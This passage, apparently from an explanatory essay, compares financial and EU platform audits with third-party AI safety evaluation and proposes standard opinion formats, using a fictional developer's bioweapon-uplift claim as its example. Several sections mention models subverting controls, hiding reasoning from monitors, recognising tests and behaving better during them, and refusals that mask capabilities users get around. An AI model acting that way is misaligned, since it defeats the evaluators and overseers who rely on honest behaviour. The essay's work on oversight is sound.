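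Deloitte found in its review of the first round of audits that platforms' benchmarks vary widely. If one platform promises to answer complaints within a day and another within two weeks, an auditor who applies each platform's own standard may approve the slower one and fail the faster one for taking 30 hours. Comparing the two audit opinions would be misleading.

Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, since Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the Act, not with the platform's reading of it. EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, excludes opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's feed without profiling did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention the problem.

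The Commission is partly to blame. Under its regulation, an auditor who has doubts about a benchmark that the platform meets must conclude "positive with comments", which comes close to letting the platform define compliance. By contrast, ISAE 3000 calls for neutral benchmarks, and one that a company chose to suit itself may not be neutral.

Holznagel also criticises how little the auditors tested. In its report on YouTube, EY gives no opinion on the design or operation of the platform's algorithms because, it says, algorithms may not work consistently as intended. That risk seems a better reason to test them than to leave them out. Readers also struggle to check the auditors' work. Platforms may remove confidential information from the published reports, and Albert notes that researchers found the descriptions of methods and evidence too vague to follow.

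Official guidelines could help auditors judge compliance. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, which state that asking users for their age is not enough. Third-round reports began to appear in late 2026, and most companies now measure themselves against these guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

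### What the Commission did

The Commission treats audits as one source of information among several and makes its own legal findings. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 requests for information, 15 of which had led to investigations. Two of the investigations ended with binding promises, and one with a €120 million fine for X in December 2025 over its advertising archive and other transparency failures. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, AliExpress's auditor had declined to judge how well the company managed systemic risks.

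It is hard to tell whether the audits influenced these decisions, since the Commission had opened some of the investigations before any audit appeared. As of Albert's article in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may skip assessing duties that are under investigation.

### Why negative opinions are so much more common

Much of the difference from financial audits comes from the rule for combining conclusions into an overall opinion. A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts despite immaterial errors in single items, whereas a platform fails if it breaches one duty. The 6 percent rate for individual duties is a better guide to how strict the auditors are, although it has no exact counterpart in a financial audit.

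Timing matters too. As with a missing internal control, a platform cannot go back and send last year's late notices on time.

A negative opinion also has milder consequences for a platform than for a company that files accounts with the SEC. The platform has to publish a response and may attract the European Commission's attention, but it can keep operating. Since nearly every platform receives a negative opinion, none stands out for having failed.

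The high rate is therefore weak evidence that platform auditors are more independent than financial auditors. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, who seldom gave a negative conclusion on the duties that call for the most judgment.

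## What a standard format for negative findings could look like in AI evaluation

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have begun to hire outside evaluators to check their safety claims. The evaluators test what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its developer's safeguards work. They have no prescribed scale of opinions, so each words its findings as it sees fit, within any terms it has agreed with the developer.

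### What six developers have promised

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement named for the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement.

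The accord omits much of what auditing standards cover. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these provisions. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers that Mascellino describes includes a duty to publish. After a bad finding, the committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

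In early December the companies agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor by December 31, put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will hold it to. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

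State laws require disclosure rather than audits. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach.

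The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified, independent evaluators test their riskiest models. Developers may skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The results go to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. None of these rules gives evaluators a fixed set of verdicts.

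### How evaluators word disagreement now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has written some of the most prominent outside reviews. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the work of people relying on it. Anthropic considered the risk very low but not completely negligible. In a published review, METR agreed with this conclusion but disputed parts of the argument.

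A financial auditor would rarely need to write a review that accepts the conclusion but not all the reasoning. If Northfield Tools, the fictional manufacturer, values its inventory correctly for a poor reason, the figure is still right and the auditor can approve it. Nobody can count sabotage risk the way they count inventory, so the argument makes up most of the evidence. When METR writes such a review, readers need to know whether its objections, taken together, could have changed the conclusion. Prose can explain this better than a label can, but a hurried reader may remember only that "METR agreed" or "METR objected".

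Evaluators have recently gained much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

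OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders employee-level access. The pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praises the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An accounting firm in talks to sell itself to an audit client would have serious trouble claiming to be independent.

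Apollo Research's terms come closest to an auditing standard. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
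- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

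In auditing terms, this is a right to disclose a scope limitation. But Apollo's terms do not specify how large a gap must be before Apollo withholds a conclusion. A financial auditor would have to choose between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer, and readers could tell from the label which one the auditor had chosen.

### How deeply the evaluator looked

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit can support, not what its verdict is. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the company's systems, decisions and risks as a whole. At the fourth level, they could rule out material deception by the company.

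The first level is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for any developer within about a year of the state of the art. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on company statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the practical obstacles well but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

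The paper also calls for audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Its executive summary does not define a set of possible conclusions, so two audits at the same assurance level could reach opposite conclusions and look alike on the cover.

Readers need both scales, one for the verdict and one for how thorough the evaluation was. Suppose one evaluator spends a week testing a released model and finds nothing wrong. Another spends four months inside a rival company and finds that its safety claim holds except for one product. A customer who saw only the verdicts would prefer the first company, although its evaluator could have missed far more.

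Financial auditors mostly avoid this confusion because every annual audit aims at the same high level of assurance. For other kinds of work, the IAASB's general standard allows a shallower check that gives "limited assurance", which the auditor signals by writing that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a problem. From this wording, readers can tell how far the auditor looked as well as what it found. AI evaluators could similarly reserve "the claim is fairly stated" for audits deep enough to support it.

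### What could go into a standard report

Some parts of a standard report already appear in proposals or contracts for AI evaluation. Others are inferences from how financial audits work:

| Part of the report | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| Scope, reasoning and recommendations | Brundage and colleagues |
| Level of assurance | Brundage and colleagues |
| Conditions that end the report's validity | Brundage and colleagues |
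| What the developer withheld, and how this limits the conclusions | Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI |
| One of four fixed opinions on each claim | Inference from auditing standards |
| The words "except for" in every qualified opinion | Inference from auditing standards |
| A warning with a fixed phrase and an end date | Inference from going-concern paragraphs |

An opinion on each claim would probably work better than one verdict on the whole company. The figures in a set of accounts are connected, so an auditor can sensibly judge them as a whole. But whether a model helps criminals is a separate question from whether thieves could steal it. Readers would learn as little from a single verdict on both as they do from the overall verdicts in the European Union's platform audits, which nearly every platform fails.

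### One safety claim and four opinions

Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, claims that none of its models can give serious help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so Larkfield asks untrained volunteers to complete a harmless laboratory exercise that requires similar skills. It announces in advance that it will count a model as giving serious help if the model raises the share of volunteers who succeed by at least 10 percentage points.

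Of 400 volunteers with only the internet, 48 succeed, or 12 percent. Of another 400 who also use Larkfield's main model, 60 succeed, or 15 percent. The model adds 3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 8, which is below the limit. If the evaluator checks the method, repeats part of the test and finds no problem, it can give an unqualified opinion. If each group had only 100 volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would extend past 12 points, so the evaluator could not rule out serious help. Larkfield would have to recruit more volunteers or accept a modified opinion.

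Suppose Larkfield has also trained a version of the model on biology papers and supplied it to 30 vetted research laboratories, assuming that the first result applied to this version too. The evaluator tests this version with 100 volunteers and 32 succeed, which is 20 percentage points more than with the internet alone. This is a material error in the claim, but it concerns one version that few people can use. The evaluator writes that the claim is fairly stated "except for" the laboratories' version, gives the result and explains what it means.

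If Larkfield offered that version to the public, the same error should lead to an adverse opinion. In accounting, readers can correct one wrong figure and use the rest. But someone looking for help with a weapon will pick whichever version gives the most help, so one dangerous version on public sale defeats the whole claim. Under an AI standard, auditors would therefore have to judge pervasiveness by whether the people the claim is about could still get what it rules out, rather than by the share of products or users affected.

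A different error could affect every test. Suppose the main model often refused to answer, and Larkfield counted these refusals as evidence that it lacked the knowledge. The evaluator repeats the test with a version that Larkfield has not trained to refuse, and 39 of 100 volunteers succeed, 27 percentage points more than with the internet. The evaluator should give an adverse opinion, because the main model has the ability but tends not to use it, and users often find ways around refusals. Larkfield could then narrow its claim, as a company might correct its accounts, and ask the evaluator to test whether its safeguards stop people from getting this help.

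Finally, suppose Larkfield will not hand over the version without refusal training. The evaluator sees a model that declines to help and cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or was trained to refuse. The evaluator has no basis for calling the claim true or false, so it should disclaim an opinion. If Larkfield withheld only the laboratories' version, a qualified opinion would be enough.

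| | Limited to part of the claim | Undermines the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator finds an error | Qualified opinion: the laboratories' version gives serious help | Adverse opinion: Larkfield mistook refusals for inability |
| The evaluator cannot get the evidence | Qualified opinion: no access to the laboratories' version | Disclaimer: no access to a version without refusal training |

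The bottom row may matter most in practice. Developers have good reasons to protect some information, and evaluators who depend on their goodwill may be tempted to present a model they couldn't test as a detail of method. The wording rule for financial auditors would prevent this by requiring evaluators to base the exception on what the laboratories' version might have shown, rather than on the limits on their access.

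### A warning with an end date

A safety claim can be true today but unlikely to stay true. Suppose Larkfield's released models pass every test, but a model due out in the spring already adds 9 points halfway through its training. The evaluator could give an unqualified opinion on the present claim and add a sentence in a prescribed form: "There is substantial doubt that this claim will remain true through June 30, 2027."

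The opinion would stay unqualified only if Larkfield itself disclosed the 9-point result. As with going-concern paragraphs, the standard should also forbid conditional wording, such as "unless Larkfield adds safeguards". Six months is an arbitrary period, but it would often cover the next release without requiring anyone to predict several generations of models.

The PCAOB has never defined "substantial doubt", and AI evaluators could avoid this mistake by setting a probability threshold for issuing a warning. At a threshold of one in three, as many as two thirds of the warnings could prove false even if evaluators judged the odds perfectly. That might be acceptable if a warning only led customers and regulators to prepare, but not if it automatically stopped a release.

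Brundage and colleagues also suggest that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. If Larkfield connected its model to laboratory robots in March, the opinion would lapse that day. This rule would cover changes that the evaluator could not foresee and so could not include in the warning.

A warning about Larkfield's next model would not make the model more capable, so AI evaluators could not justify silence by arguing that a warning might cause the failure it predicts. Criminals could, however, learn from the warning which model to try. An evaluator could therefore give the developer a fixed period to fix the problem before publishing the finding, as security researchers do with software flaws. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also provide for "responsible disclosure periods".

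### Whether developers can be held to agreed criteria

One objection is that AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting rules auditors use. A reasonable expert might set Larkfield's limit at 5 points or 20, or reject the laboratory exercise as a poor substitute for the real task. If every developer chooses its own test and limit, "fairly stated" will mean something different at each company. The platform audits already have this problem, because each platform largely sets its own benchmarks.

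Government has so far given evaluators little public help. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework that federal agencies use to review frontier models. Evaluators cannot use the framework's criteria as a public standard while they are confidential. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they would be writing the rules for their own audits.

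A standard format could still help before the criteria are settled. If evaluators had to judge the criteria as well as the claim, as the IAASB's general standard requires, they could tell readers that Larkfield's 10-point limit is too loose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. Even a rough threshold, like the accountants' 5 percent rule of thumb, has some value if the developer publishes it before the test, because nobody can then move it to fit the result.

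A graded opinion works only for a specific claim, such as "The model cannot help a novice complete this exercise." An evaluator should refuse to give an opinion on a claim as vague as "Our safety culture is strong."

### Silence, liability and inspection

Fixed opinions also do little if nobody has to publish them. METR and Apollo Research will publish reports under their current arrangements, but a developer with a less outspoken auditor could send the report only to its board committee, which might do as little as Enron's did. A developer could also publish its good reports and withhold the bad ones, so that the public saw only unqualified opinions.

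Brundage and colleagues accept that outsiders may get a summary or a redacted version while the board receives the full report. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the developer cannot redact the opinion. A public register could list every audit when it begins and later add its level of assurance and its opinion on each claim. It should also list withdrawals, since an evaluator that leaves before reporting may have met the worst obstruction. The proposal for a register is an inference from the gaps in counts of audit opinions, and no developer has agreed to one.

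Evaluators also have less to fear than financial auditors if they stay silent. They face no inspector like the PCAOB, and no law like section 11 of the Securities Act lets the public sue them over a careless audit. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator expects $5 million of future work from Larkfield, and an adverse opinion would raise the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. Reporting the error would cost the evaluator $2 million on average. If silence carries a 10 percent chance of later exposure and a $1 million loss of reputation, it would cost $100,000 on average. The loss from exposure would have to be $20 million for the two average costs to be equal.

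This calculation is too simple for nonprofit evaluators, which may care more about their mission than about fees. But even an evaluator that takes no fee can lose the access it needs to do its work. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent study of alternatives to payment by the audited company. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to hold auditors accountable, for instance by withdrawing accreditation.

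Evidence from financial auditing gives some support to the last idea, because foreign auditors issued more negative reports once American inspectors could examine them. It also suggests that officials should not be able to replace the new body's leaders at will, because developers could then lobby for gentler inspections, as audit firms can now.

### Models that change within weeks

A company's accounts for last year stay the same while the auditor examines them, but an AI developer may change its model, its safeguards or the model's tools every few weeks. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

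Testing only the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose earlier in development. A misaligned model might do damage inside the company long before its release. Apollo sells evaluations and stands to gain from earlier access, but its argument is also a reason for the opinion to name the period and uses it covers. An opinion on "the model released on March 1" would not cover what earlier versions did in February.

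Some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it, so even a well-designed check might give a false result. Auditors face a loosely similar problem when a dishonest manager moves stock into a warehouse before they arrive, and they respond with surprise visits and records the manager does not control. Evaluators can look at a model's behaviour in ordinary use or study its internal workings. If these methods cannot show whether good behaviour in tests was genuine, the appropriate opinion in the table is a disclaimer, although evaluators may hesitate to say publicly that they cannot tell.

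Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest and occasional deep audits of those that change more slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. This would keep opinions more current, but it would also give evaluators a larger stake in keeping the client, because a permanent monitoring contract is worth more than a single test.

### A small pool of evaluators

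Larkfield might struggle to find anyone suitable. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes the search for evaluators whom both industry and government will trust. Critics have attacked some of these evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about advanced AI. Unlike a client's fees, such ties could make an evaluator too harsh instead of too lenient. Published criteria and a second evaluator's re-check would help with both kinds of conflict.

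Traditional audit firms have staff and rules on independence, but many know little about frontier models. Technical groups have the opposite problem. Desai expects good audits to need both kinds of expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work. Anthropic is already working with the consulting firm Accenture and the evaluators METR and SecureBio.

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest after a reform that included assigning them at random. Random assignment would be hard in AI evaluation because so few groups are qualified. METR, for example, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A small pool limits a developer's chances of finding a more lenient evaluator, but each evaluator may depend heavily on a handful of developers. Random re-checks might be easier to introduce than random assignment. A second group could repeat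 a few of the tests behind each opinion, without the first group knowing which ones.

### What happens after a negative opinion

If a regulator required an unqualified opinion before a model could be released, it could reproduce a weakness of the SEC's rule. Developers would fix some errors before the report came out. But an adverse opinion might delay a product worth billions of dollars, so the evaluator would face great pressure to call an error immaterial or to accept a vaguer claim. Outsiders would not learn that the evaluator and developer had disagreed.

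Defenders of a strict rule can reply that the public, unlike an investor who can sell shares in a company with bad accounts, cannot opt out of the risk from a model that helps someone make a weapon. A regulator would find it hard to defend allowing a release after receiving an adverse opinion on a claim about that risk.

The evidence from auditing suggests treating the two rows of the table differently. Larkfield can withdraw or narrow a false claim, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to accept an adverse opinion on a grave risk. Evidence may be missing for an honest reason, such as a test that nobody yet knows how to run, and an automatic ban would push evaluators to claim to know more than they do. For those cases, a regulator could accept a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, require the developer to publish it, and set a date for closing the gap. It could also take the release decision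 away from the evaluator who writes the opinion.
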